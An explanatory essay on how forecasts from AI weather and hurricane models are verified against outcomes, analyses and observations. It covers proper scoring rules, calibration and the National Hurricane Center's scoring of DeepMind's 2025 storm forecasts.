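# Verifying predictions from systems that outperform the humans checking them

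## What it means to check a better predictor

Forecast verification means comparing predictions with what later happened. Meteorologists have argued over how to do it for well over a century. Brier (1950) noted in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that the controversy had already lasted more than fifty years, and attributed much of it to the difficulty of agreeing on what makes a forecast good.

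Weather forecasts came at first from people and later from physics-based models, which solve equations taken from physical theory. Since about 2022 they have also come from AI models trained on records of past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation whose physics-based model is a usual standard of comparison, now runs both kinds side by side. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that for most quantities the AI system's errors some days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller than the physics-based model's. The AI system also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately, though it tends to underestimate their strength.

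An expert deciding whether to rely on a forecasting system would ordinarily check its forecast by making one of her own, or by consulting a model she already trusts, and looking for disagreement. Once the new system is more accurate than both, she learns much less from a disagreement, because the error may well be hers or the trusted model's. She needs a check that does not require her to predict well. Whether one exists depends mostly on when and in what form the right answer becomes available.

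### When the right answer becomes available

A forecast of tomorrow's weather can soon be checked against the outcome. Reading a thermometer takes no skill at forecasting, so a poor forecaster can grade an excellent one. The grades also accumulate quickly. ECMWF's current AI system issues 51 forecasts four times a day, each reaching 15 days ahead in six-hour steps, according to the centre's guide, *AIFS ENS v2*. But anyone who acts on a forecast does so before its outcome is known, relying on the record of earlier forecasts and the assumption that tomorrow is enough like the days that record covers. In *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) urge caution about this assumption because evaluations of AI weather models have covered a few years at most, which is short compared with the timescales of many atmospheric processes.

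A computer-checked proof can be verified without waiting for an outcome. Its author writes it in a formal language, and a program confirms that every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Running the program takes almost no ability, even when finding the proof took extraordinary ability. A human reader still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means, but this is usually much less work than following the proof.

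For other predictions, neither kind of help is available. Nobody can look up the weather of 2060, and no program can confirm a forecast of it by applying fixed rules to the text. Advice on a policy that no government has tried is even harder to check. If the government rejects the advice, it can't observe the policy's effects, and if it accepts, it sees what happened under the policy but not what would have happened without it. Bröcker and colleagues list a case of this kind among their open questions: researchers increasingly use AI in long climate simulations, which are harder to verify and may inform policy decisions.

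The boundaries between these kinds of prediction are not sharp. The outcomes of most weather forecasts are known soon, but a flood of a size that comes once in two centuries leaves hardly any outcomes to score, so forecasting one is more like making predictions about 2060.

### How the two kinds of weather model work

Physics in Action's *How do we predict the weather?*, an explainer from the University of Oxford, begins with a tennis ball. Newton's second law gives the ball's acceleration from the forces on it at one moment. A computer can then work out where the ball will be a fraction of a second later and repeat the calculation from the new position. A physics-based weather model treats the air in much the same way. It divides the atmosphere into boxes, gives each box a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind, and uses equations to work out how these change. According to the Met Office's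 *Using a computer model to make a forecast*, the model repeatedly steps the forecast a few minutes further into the future.

Some important processes are too small for the boxes to capture. According to the mathematics magazine Plus, grid points in the most detailed models lie about 1.5 kilometres apart horizontally, and anything that happens inside a box, such as a cloud, is represented by an approximate formula. Developers tune these formulas to data, so even physics-based models don't rely on physics alone.

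The calculation also needs a starting state, and observations alone do not supply one. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, receives around half a million observations a day, yet large areas of ocean and much of the upper air have few or none. Forecasters fill the gaps with a short forecast made from the previous starting state. Combining this forecast with the observations is called data assimilation. According to ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on the subject, the centre uses a program that repeatedly adjusts the short forecast's initial conditions to bring the forecast closer to the observations in space and time, while keeping it consistent with physical laws. The result, called the analysis, is a best estimate of the atmosphere's state at one moment.

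A reanalysis applies the same procedure to past decades using one fixed system, so that software changes don't appear as changes in the weather. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on reanalysis describes ERA5, which goes back to 1940 and is used to train most AI weather models. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the first data from ERA5's successor.

An AI weather model usually starts from the same analysis as a physics-based one, but it contains no equations of motion. During training, the model receives the state of the atmosphere at one time and predicts the state a few hours later. A program compares this prediction with the analysis for that later time and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to shrink the difference. Lang and Magnusson report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the first version of ECMWF's system has 229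 million parameters and was trained on ERA5 for 1979–2017 and on the centre's own daily analyses for 2016–2023. To make a forecast, the model repeatedly uses its own output as the next input. A single graphics processor produces a forecast in less than a minute, according to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*.

Ben-Bouallègue (2026), in *What is a realistic forecast?*, describes the change from physics-based to AI models as a shift from deduction to induction. In a physics-based model, people deduce the forecast from rules they already hold. Training an AI model induces the rules from data and stores them as millions of numbers that a machine can apply but a person cannot read. A meteorologist can examine a physics-based model's equations before it has made any forecasts, but with an AI model she has to rely far more on examining the forecasts themselves.

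Most AI models still depend on physics-based ones, however, because an analysis supplies both their training targets and their starting point. When ECMWF made substantial changes to its analysis in 2026, Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, found that the old AI model's errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20%, even though the model itself had not changed. They fixed this by training a new version partly on the new analyses. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an alternative, an experimental model that trains on and starts from observations only.

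The atmosphere is chaotic, so in both physics-based and AI models, tiny errors in the starting state grow until they spoil the forecast. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same time, whose spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble has 51 members, 50 of which use slightly altered starting states and models. Its AI ensemble also alters the starting states, and adds random noise inside the model. If 36 of the 51 members predict rain in a town, a forecaster can put the chance of rain at about 70%.

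### Baselines and unseen cases

An error of two degrees means little by itself, so meteorologists compare it with the error of a baseline, a simple or established predictor. Skill is the percentage by which the new forecast's error is smaller than the baseline's. If the baseline misses the temperature by 2.0 degrees on average and the new model by 1.8, the new model has a skill of 10%. The choice of baseline matters a great deal, because almost any competent model easily beats the rule "tomorrow will be like today", while a gain of 10% over ECMWF's physics-based ensemble is a serious achievement.

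The comparison also has to use cases that could not have shaped the model. A held-out test uses data kept from the model and, ideally, from its developers, who might otherwise keep adjusting the model until its test score improved. *WeatherNext 3*, a paper on Google DeepMind's 2026 weather model of the same name, reports such a test. The developers trained the model partly on weather station readings, then measured its errors at stations it had not seen. They found that these errors were significantly smaller than those of other global models.

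Unseen is a weaker condition than out-of-distribution, which means outside the range or kind of cases in the training data. A new weather station in an ordinary valley is unseen, but the training data include thousands of similar places. A good score there gives little assurance that the system would predict well in a world whose oceans are all several degrees warmer, which is out-of-distribution.

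Another way of checking applies to surrogates, machine-learned models that stand in for a physics-based model or an experiment, usually because they run much faster. In *AI and climate modeling update*, a post on the blog RealClimate, the climate scientist Gavin (2026) attributes much of their success to researchers being able to test a surrogate's results directly against the original model. Researchers don't have to wait for an outcome, but the test measures only agreement with the original. If the surrogate is right where the original is wrong, the test counts the improvement as an error, and only observations can show that the surrogate is better.

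### Scoring a probability

Neither rain nor dry weather can prove a forecast of "70% chance of rain" wrong. The Brier score, in its now common form, records each outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, then averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome over many forecasts. Lower scores are better. For a 70% forecast, the squared difference is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

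To see why the Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70% and is deciding what probability to announce. The table gives the penalty she should expect, given that belief, under the Brier score and under a rule that uses the size of the gap without squaring it.

| Probability she announces | Expected Brier penalty | Expected penalty without squaring |
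|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A forecaster judged by the Brier score does best by announcing the probability she believes, though she would do best by claiming certainty if the errors were not squared. If she believes q and announces p, her expected Brier penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her announcement doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. A scoring rule is called proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probabilities she believes. The statistician Gneiting gives the example of a company that hires a forecaster and can count on getting his best assessment only if honesty minimises his expected penalty.

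Proper scores also matter when developers train an AI model. Training pushes the model towards whatever earns the lowest penalty, so an improper score would push it towards exaggerated or timid probabilities. For quantities such as temperature, meteorologists often use the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect adds up Brier scores for every possible threshold (below 10 degrees, below 11, and so on). ECMWF trains its AI ensemble on this score and also uses it to compare the AI ensemble with the physics-based one. Bröcker and colleagues ask whether this is circular, and leave the question open. The worry is reasonable, since the ranking of two imperfect forecasters can depend on which score is used, even if both scores are proper.

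Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on ensembles gives the example of a forecaster who states a 70% chance that temperatures will pass some threshold, and who should turn out right in 70% of such cases. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so nobody can use it to check a single prediction about 2060.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but tells residents nothing they couldn't learn from an almanac. A second forecaster says "90%" on a quarter of the days and "10%" on the rest. It rains on exactly 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, so she is also perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts help residents decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, where lower is better, is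 0.21 for the constant forecast and 0.09 for hers.

Statisticians split the Brier score into three parts. Uncertainty measures how unpredictable the event is for someone who knows only its overall frequency. Reliability measures the departure from calibration, and resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones. The score equals uncertainty plus reliability minus resolution. In a worked example by the forecasting researcher Kolassa, with 64 predictions and 30 successes, uncertainty is 0.249, reliability 0.012 and resolution 0.061, for a score of 0.199. Perfect calibration would improve that score by only 0.012, so most of the possible improvement would have to come from better separating likely cases from unlikely ones.

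### Three kinds of realism

A good score does not guarantee that a forecast looks like weather. Ben-Bouallègue, who works at ECMWF, distinguishes three things that people mean when they ask whether a forecast is realistic, and gives each its own test:

- Functional realism is closeness to the observation on a given occasion. The test is verification: apply a scoring function to each forecast and its observation, then average.
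- Structural realism is statistical agreement on average. The test is diagnostics: compare the mean, the variability or the amount of fine detail in the forecasts with the same features of the observations.
- Physical realism is compatibility with known physics. The test is falsification: ask whether the forecast describes something that could happen at all.

(Engineers use the first of these words differently. For them verification asks whether a program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its predictions with experiments.)

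A forecast can be closer to the outcomes on average and yet match their statistics less well. Suppose the wind at a port tomorrow will be either 10 or 30 metres per second, with equal chances. A model that always outputs 20 has a squared error of 100 every time. A model that outputs 10 or 30 at random has exactly the right statistics, but its squared error is zero half the time and 400 the other half, for an average of 200. The first model scores better even though the wind is never 20. This is why the first AI weather models, which developers trained to minimise squared error, produced overly smooth maps. Conversely, more realistic forecasts may not score better. Clare and colleagues found that the 2026 version of ECMWF's single-forecast AI model had more realistic variability and vertical air motion than its predecessor, but that these improvements did not translate directly into better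 scores. Ensembles largely avoid this conflict, because better reliability improves the score under a proper scoring rule.

Ben-Bouallègue uses the philosopher Karl Popper's word falsification for cases where an established theory refutes a forecast, whereas Popper used it for observations that could refute a theory. Forecasts of negative rainfall are easy to refute this way, and ECMWF's developers now rule them out in the design of the model. Other cases need an expert, because some AI models produce statistically plausible features that anyone who understands the weather system in question would recognise as mistakes. Scoring rules usually miss these mistakes. Meteorologists have not settled whether or how physical realism can be quantified.

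Falsification is useful for checking a better predictor because it doesn't require an outcome. Verification and diagnostics both need observations to compare with, whereas a physicist can reject a forecast for 2060 today if it creates energy from nothing. But passing this test doesn't show that a forecast is right. A forecast can obey every known physical law and still put the storm in the wrong country, as the misses of physics-based models regularly show. A pass also means less for an AI model. Bröcker and colleagues point out that designers build many physical balances into a physics-based model, so a violation reveals a mistake in its design or code, while an AI model at best learns these balances in training. An AI model that respects them in every case examined so far may therefore still violate them in the next.

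Storm Ciarán, which struck Britain and north-western Europe in November 2023, shows that the three tests can give very different results for a single event. In the case study that Ben-Bouallègue cites, the AI models captured the storm's track well, but they generally underestimated its strongest winds and sometimes represented the processes that intensified it poorly. Their forecasts were reliable enough for someone who only needed to know where the storm was heading, but not for a harbour master deciding whether the moorings would hold.

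## Scoring hurricane forecasts after the storm

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) scores its own forecasts every year and applies the same rules to the models its forecasters consult. In 2025 it used AI models in live forecasting for the first time. One of them, from Google DeepMind, predicted the paths of Atlantic storms up to three days ahead more accurately than the NHC's forecasters did. The NHC reported this itself, using a scoring procedure that largely predates AI weather models.

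### From forecast to error

While a tropical cyclone (the general term for hurricanes and similar but weaker storms) is active, the National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a forecast every six hours. Each forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and its maximum wind speed at eight times from 12 to 120 hours ahead. According to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the NHC scores each forecast as originally issued, even if the storm does something unexpected and forecasters put out a special advisory.

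After the season, the NHC compares these forecasts with the best track, a reconstruction of each storm's position and strength at six-hour intervals. Analysts deliberately smooth the best track. A hurricane's eye may wobble to one side and back within hours. A forecaster working in real time often can't tell a wobble from a turn, but an analyst who knows what the storm did next can leave the wobble out. The best track may therefore put a storm 5–10 miles from where its eye clearly was at that hour.

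Track error is the distance over the Earth's surface between the forecast and best-track positions, in nautical miles (one is 1.85 kilometres). Intensity error is the absolute difference between the forecast and best-track wind speeds, in knots. A forecast counts only if the system is a tropical or subtropical cyclone in the best track both at the start of the forecast and at the time being forecast.

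The NHC separately checks the calibration of its forecasts of whether storms will form. In the Atlantic in 2025, the two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, but in the seven-day forecasts, storms formed more often than the stated chances of 10–30% implied.

### Putting every model on the same footing

Some storms are much harder to predict than others, so the NHC compares models only on forecasts for the same storms at the same hours. In 2025, official 48-hour track forecasts for the Atlantic missed by an average of 53.4 nautical miles over all 148 cases, but by only 49.2 over the 135 cases for which every model in the comparison had a forecast. The errors in the other 13 must have averaged about 97 nautical miles. If the NHC had not matched cases, a model that was unavailable for those 13 would have looked more accurate than it was.

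*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) follows the NHC's procedure in testing DeepMind's hurricane model and spells out a further condition: a case counts only if every model in the comparison still predicts an active cyclone. A model is therefore not penalized for predicting a storm's end too early. It is not penalized for predicting the end too late either, because cases don't count once the best track no longer shows a cyclone. These scores measure how well a model places an existing storm, but barely measure how well it predicts when the storm will end.

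Timing is another source of unfairness. The official forecast for noon, Universal Time, goes out at 3 p.m. The noon run of the main US physics-based model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), isn't ready until about 4 p.m., so forecasters have to use the 6 a.m. run, which already contains a prediction for noon. If that run put the storm 20 nautical miles west of its observed noon position, a program smooths the predicted track and shifts it east to pass through the observed position, moving the later positions with it. The program corrects the wind speed in a similar way. The NHC uses runs that are up to 12 hours old. Its main comparisons use these adjusted versions, so it judges each model on the guidance that forecasters could have had in time.

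### Turning an error into skill

The NHC calculates skill as:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for track forecasts is CLIPER5, a statistical model named for "climatology and persistence". It uses the storm's present motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the current state of the atmosphere. In 2025 the official Atlantic forecasts had an average 48-hour error of 53.4 nautical miles, compared with 190.6 for CLIPER5, according to the NHC. The official error was 72% smaller than the baseline's, which gives the forecasts a skill of 72%.

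Skill helps distinguish bad forecasting from difficult storms. Official five-day forecasts of Atlantic storm intensity missed by 20.4 knots on average in 2025, up from 13.6 knots over the previous five years, but their skill rose from 32% to 46%. Skill rose because the error of the intensity baseline (a similar statistical model) grew even more, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots, in a year when three Atlantic hurricanes reached Category 5, the top of the scale.

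Critics have objected that such baselines measure difficulty poorly. In reply, Cangialosi and colleagues cite an unpublished NHC study of 1990–2009, in which the baseline's error accounted for 67% of the year-to-year variation in official track errors at 24 hours, but only 23% at 120 hours. So the objection is partly valid for five-day forecasts, and the NHC accepts that the baselines are less useful for judging a single storm. These limitations don't affect the ranking of two models on the same cases, since both are compared with the same baseline.

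### DeepMind's model in 2025

In *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*, DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2024) had already applied the NHC's procedure to four earlier AI models, using northern-hemisphere storms from May to November 2023. The models' track errors were comparable to those of the best operational models, but their intensity forecasts needed substantial correction. Alet and colleagues attribute this to AI weather models learning from analyses whose grid is too coarse to contain a hurricane's strongest winds. The maximum wind read off the predicted map is therefore too low. To address this, DeepMind trained its hurricane model on best tracks as well as analyses, and the model predicts a storm's position and maximum wind directly.

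The model began issuing public forecasts on 12 June 2025. The NHC scored the model's ensemble mean, which averages the positions and wind speeds its members predict. The table uses data from Cangialosi and colleagues to show average errors for the 2025 season. Each pair lists the official forecast's error first and DeepMind's second.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic track (nautical miles) | Eastern Pacific track (nautical miles) | Atlantic intensity (knots) | Eastern Pacific intensity (knots) |
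|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 / 19.6 | 18.0 / 18.3 | 6.1 / 7.1 | 5.4 / 6.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 / 26.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
| 48 | 49.2 / 41.4 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 72 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| 96 | 113.9 / 111.7 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
| 120 | 168.5 / 173.1 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

The NHC wrote that DeepMind's model "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours. "Slightly" is a fair description of the difference in skill at 48 hours, when the official forecasts scored 74% on these cases and DeepMind's model scored 78%. But skill is measured against a baseline that misses by 191 nautical miles, an error so large that any two good forecasts get similar scores. Compared directly with the official forecast, DeepMind's error was 16% smaller at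 48 hours and 18% smaller at 72. Those are large margins in a field where forecasters have worked for decades to reduce errors.

In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model did better than the official forecasts at lead times from 48 to 120 hours, and by more than a quarter at 96 hours. The official forecasts themselves set accuracy records that season at every lead time from 24 to 120 hours.

The model had no such lead on intensity. In the Atlantic it was less accurate than the forecasters at 12 hours, a little more accurate from 36 to 60, and less accurate again at 120. In the eastern Pacific the forecasters were more accurate at every lead time. Still, the model was much better than most global models. At 48 hours, ECMWF's physics-based model missed Atlantic wind speeds by 24.3 knots and the baseline missed by 22.9, giving the ECMWF model a skill of about −6%.

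An ensemble mean has an advantage over a single forecast, as Alet and colleagues acknowledge, because averaging cancels some of the members' errors. But the comparison also included the mean of the GFS ensemble, which had a 48-hour Atlantic track error of 68.4 nautical miles, compared with 41.4 for DeepMind's, so averaging can't explain most of the gap. On 25 September, mid-season, DeepMind replaced the program in its live model that turns the neural network's output into storm tracks, which noticeably improved the intensity forecasts. The 2025 intensity scores therefore largely describe a version that forecasters no longer use.

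### Rapid intensification

Forecasters especially fear rapid intensification, in which a storm's maximum winds increase by at least 30 knots within 24 hours. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025. The NHC scores forecasts of them with the critical success index, which is the number of hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. If ten episodes occur and a forecaster predicts eight, five of them correctly, she has five hits, five misses and three false alarms, for an index of 5/13, or 0.38. The index does not count the many occasions when forecasters correctly predicted no rapid intensification.

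For storms of 2023–25 that intensified rapidly, the official forecasts detected more episodes than the models available in real time, and had a higher index, in both ocean basins. This evidence leaves open whether DeepMind's AI model predicts rapid intensification better than human forecasters do, because the model was most likely not in the sample. Cangialosi and colleagues do not mention it in their account of these cases, and it was live in only the last of the three seasons. They also name ECMWF's physics-based model as the best individual model for Atlantic tracks over the same three years, which would be surprising if DeepMind's had been a candidate.

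### Claims about the 2025 season

Press accounts compared DeepMind's model with other forecasts before the NHC had finished its verification. Fortune (2025) reported that the model had beaten the official forecast of Hurricane Erin for the first 72 hours. It also beat the official track forecasts over the full season, but nobody could have inferred that from one storm. The technology site TechSpot wrote that the model had "decisively outperformed" physics-based models. This was right for Atlantic tracks up to three days ahead. At 48 hours, DeepMind's error was 41.4 nautical miles, compared with 65.2 for ECMWF's physics-based model and 78.9 for the GFS. At five days, though, the ECMWF model was about as accurate as DeepMind's. In the eastern Pacific, the best physics-based hurricane model had a five-day wind speed error of 12.0 knots, compared with 16.7 for DeepMind's.

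Google DeepMind (2026) describes the gain as an extra day, with three-day forecasts as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The NHC's figures allow only a rough check, because the three-day sample contains fewer cases than the two-day one. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's three-day track error of 66.5 nautical miles was close to the two-day error of 65.2 for ECMWF's physics-based model. DeepMind's lead over the official forecast was smaller, at less than half a day, since the official forecast's error at 60 hours was 62.2 nautical miles.

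Officials also overstated the skill of their own forecasts. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that verification shows the official forecast to be more skilful than any individual model. Among the models compared, this was true of Atlantic track forecasts over 2023–25 as a whole, but not for 2025 alone, according to the centre's own tables.

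### Preliminary results for 2026

*The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (WPLG Local 10, 2026) reports preliminary errors for 2026 up to 6 September, compiled by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. Across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, DeepMind's track errors were smaller than the official ones, by as much as 30% at five days. On intensity, it did about as well as the forecasters. A weighted combination of models that corrects for each model's past biases did better than both.

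These figures leave out ECMWF's models. In 2025 ECMWF's AI model predicted intensity less accurately than simple climatology, according to the same article. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error by a factor of three in tests on storms from 2025, though so far it applies only to the single forecast, not the ensemble.

Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October as a Category 2 storm. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) recounts that conventional models at first pointed to south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports a preliminary analysis by the company HurriLab, which used the energy score, a proper scoring rule for positions that rewards an ensemble for being close to the truth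 and for having a spread that matches its uncertainty. DeepMind's ensembles came first, the AI ensembles of ECMWF and the US weather service next, and the two physics-based ensembles a distant last, with track errors more than double the five-year average. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the physics-based ensembles were at least 24 hours late and too far west.

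A day's error in the time of landfall can ruin an evacuation plan, so this success mattered. But one storm is limited evidence of the model's general accuracy, and this one attracted analysis partly because the models disagreed so sharply about it. Lowry adds that DeepMind's model was still ahead of the official track forecasts in mid-October, according to Franklin's season-to-date figures.

Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped the westernmost Hawaiian islands in September, raises a different problem. DeepMind's model had much lower track errors than any competitor, including the NHC, but its forecasts jumped around from run to run, while the forecasters moved their track steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had homed in on the track sooner, with more consistent timing. The NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness, because officials who must order evacuations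 can't act on a forecast that swings every six hours. Scoring by average error penalizes that choice. The NHC measures consistency separately, but its published comparison for 2023–25 covers a handful of models other than DeepMind's.

Official error figures for 2026 will probably not be published until spring 2027, since the report on 2025 is dated 30 March 2026. *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), from the NHC's parent agency, NOAA, already gives the official Atlantic totals of ten named storms and one hurricane, Isaias. The Pacific was far busier, so most of the season's evidence on strong storms will come from there.

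### How much a season can prove

The Atlantic comparison for 2025 contains 135 forecasts at 48 hours and 59 at five days. Those 59 come from at most 11 storms, because DeepMind's model wasn't available for the first two of the season's 13. Most of the 11 contribute little or nothing, since a storm has to last five days to supply even one case. Successive forecasts of the same storm also tend to have similar errors, so they aren't 59 independent tests. If a model's noon forecast has the wrong winds steering a hurricane, its 6 p.m. forecast probably will too.

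Small differences in the table therefore deserve little weight. DeepMind's five-day deficit in the Atlantic averages 4.6 nautical miles over 59 forecasts, so a single forecast that missed by 271 nautical miles less would have erased it. The 72-hour lead is much more reliable, at an average of 14.9 nautical miles over 103 forecasts, though a single long-lived storm could have accounted for a good part of it. The track result is convincing because it recurs in the eastern Pacific and, on preliminary figures, in 2026, with different storms each time.

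Developers can enlarge the sample by running a model on past storms withheld from its training. Alet and colleagues did this for 2023 and 2024 in the same two basins, with 720 one-day forecasts in one comparison, and found that the model had lower track errors than the leading physics-based models at every lead time. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes* (2026) tested a related DeepMind model, one without the special training on best tracks, on 53 storms from 2025. The study included only storms that reached hurricane strength, so it can't show how often the model predicts a hurricane that never forms. Developers may also tune a model to past storms because they already know the outcomes, which they can't do with live forecasts. But DeepMind upgrades its models faster than live hurricanes accumulate, so the best-tested version is usually an old one.

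### Forecasters who have seen the AI's forecast

NHC forecasters had DeepMind's output while they wrote the official forecasts. The table therefore compares an AI model with people who were using it, and is little evidence of how well they would have done without it.

There is some evidence that DeepMind's model helped the forecasters. WPLG Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) notes that official errors usually rise and fall with those of the GFS, one of the forecasters' main sources. In 2025 the GFS's five-day Atlantic track errors were the highest in 20 years, according to preliminary figures, yet the official errors were below their five-year average. The article suggests that DeepMind's model made up for the GFS. That is plausible, but forecasters also had the ECMWF model, whose five-day error was less than half the GFS's, and consensus forecasts that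 combine several models. Measuring the effect of DeepMind's model would require a parallel set of forecasts made without looking at it, and nobody issued one.

If the AI did help the official forecasters, its lead over their forecasts understates its lead over unaided forecasters. This bias will grow as forecasters come to trust the model more. If they copied it, the two scores would be identical, and we could no longer learn anything about human ability by comparing them. CLIPER5 doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use DeepMind's forecasts, which is a good reason to keep a crude baseline long after every serious forecast has become more accurate.

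Forecasters may also be able to improve on the predictions of a model that outscores them. Hogsett points out that AI and physics-based models make different kinds of errors. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that adding DeepMind's predictions to a weighted average of other models substantially improved the average.

### Who writes the best track

The NHC's analysts produce the best track for these two basins, so the organisation whose forecasters DeepMind outscored also produced the record used to score the forecasts. This would be a serious objection in many fields, but it does little harm for hurricane tracks, chiefly because locating a storm after the event takes no skill at prediction. Satellites show the eye of a strong hurricane clearly, and aircraft fly into many of the storms that threaten land, so an analyst who wanted to make the official forecast look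 better could shift the storm's recorded position only slightly.

Honest mistakes in the best track matter even less. An error of a few miles affects every model, and over many cases such errors add noise to the scores without systematically favouring any model. The ranking changes only if the best track is biased towards one competitor's forecasts. The obvious temptation for the NHC would be to favour its own, but DeepMind's model still won.

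NOAA, however, describes a partnership between the NHC and Google to develop the use of AI hurricane models. Cangialosi and Martinez, listed first on the verification report, also co-wrote the paper on DeepMind's model, as did Franklin and Hogsett, who founded HurriLab after leaving the NHC. So the scorers have some stake in both sides. Scoring every model by fixed rules against the same best track limits how much this could affect the result.

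A subtler bias favours the AI. DeepMind trained its model on US best tracks, including the NHC's, so the model may have learned the analysts' habits, such as smoothing out wobbles, as well as how storms behave. Smoothing could easily account for the model's lead of 0.8 nautical miles at 12 hours in the Atlantic, but the analysts' habits are much less likely to explain its lead of 14.9 nautical miles at 72 hours. The bias is most worrying for the size of a storm's wind field, which DeepMind's model also predicts. The NHC lacks the observations to verify size thoroughly over much of the Atlantic, so the best track's size estimates depend more on the analysts' judgement, and a model could score well by imitating that judgement without describing the storm any better.

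## Choosing the record that forecasts are scored against

Satellites and aircraft can find the centre of a hurricane, so its best track depends mostly on observation. Much of the atmosphere has no such record. No instrument measures the temperature at every point five kilometres above the South Pacific, so meteorologists rely on an analysis, which combines observations with a short physics-based forecast. Where observations are sparse, the analysis stays close to that forecast. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) notes that both reanalyses and operational analyses only approximate the true state of the atmosphere. Yet researchers train AI weather models on them and then use them as the ground truth for scoring those models.

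### How the record can favour a model

Wahl (2026), in *Observation-based verification of AI weather prediction models*, notes that developers train most AI weather models to reproduce analyses but tune physics-based models to reduce disagreement with observations. Wahl expects AI models to inherit the known errors of the reanalysis they were trained on.

Suppose an analysis is always 1 degree too warm over a certain snowfield at night. An AI model has learned to reproduce this error, while a physics-based model predicts the temperature correctly. Scoring both against the analysis would give the AI model no error and the physics-based model an error of 1 degree, while scoring them against a thermometer on the snowfield would reverse the ranking.

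More generally, let f be the forecast's error and r the record's error, both measured from the true value. The scored error is f − r, and its average square is:

average of f² + average of r² − 2 × (average of f × r)

If every model is scored against the same record, the second term is the same for all of them and doesn't affect their ranking. The third term improves the score of any model whose errors tend to match the record's. As with hurricane tracks, errors in the record that are unrelated to the models' errors don't change the ranking, given enough cases.

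Errors in the record that are unrelated to the models' errors make the better model's percentage lead look smaller. If two models have true average squared errors of 1.0 and 0.8, the second model's is 20% lower. If the record's errors add 1.0 to both, the scores become 2.0 and 1.8, a difference of 10%.

This makes some comparisons hard to interpret. *AICON* (2026) compares the German weather service's AI model of that name with ICON, the service's physics-based model. AICON's improvement over ICON was significantly larger when measured against the analysis than against observations. Errors that AICON shares with the analysis could explain the difference. But so could unrelated errors in the comparison with observations, which requires interpolating between the heights where the model predicts and the heights where the instruments measured.

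### Reanalysis, operational analysis and direct observations

ERA5 uses the same system for every year, so forecasters can compare scores from different years. But that system dates from 2016, and its coarse grid smooths out temperature differences in mountains. A model that correctly predicts those differences gets a worse score for doing so. ECMWF also warns that the near-surface temperatures used in training can be inconsistent with ERA5's simulation of the air above, because the temperatures draw on station readings that the simulation doesn't use.

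The operational analysis comes from the current system, which has a finer grid and uses more observations. But that system relies on one of the models being scored, ECMWF's physics-based model. If the model wrongly warms some region within hours, the next analysis may keep part of that warmth, and the model's score would then leave out part of the error. The risk is greatest for short forecasts.

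Comparing the two analyses gives only a rough idea of their errors. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) point out in *HealDA* that the analyses share input data and similar components, so the difference between them probably understates ERA5's true error.

Direct observations don't contain a forecast, but a weather station measures one point, while a model predicts a value for a whole grid box. When scoring temperature forecasts, ECMWF adjusts them by 0.0065 degrees for each metre of difference between the station's height and the model's terrain (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, 2025). For a station in a valley 300 metres below the model's terrain, that is about 2 degrees. The adjustment can't account for cold air that pools in the valley overnight. Haiden scored the same forecasts against both the stations and the analysis at those stations, and found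 that the mismatch between point and box is sometimes larger than the forecast's own error (*Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, 2026).

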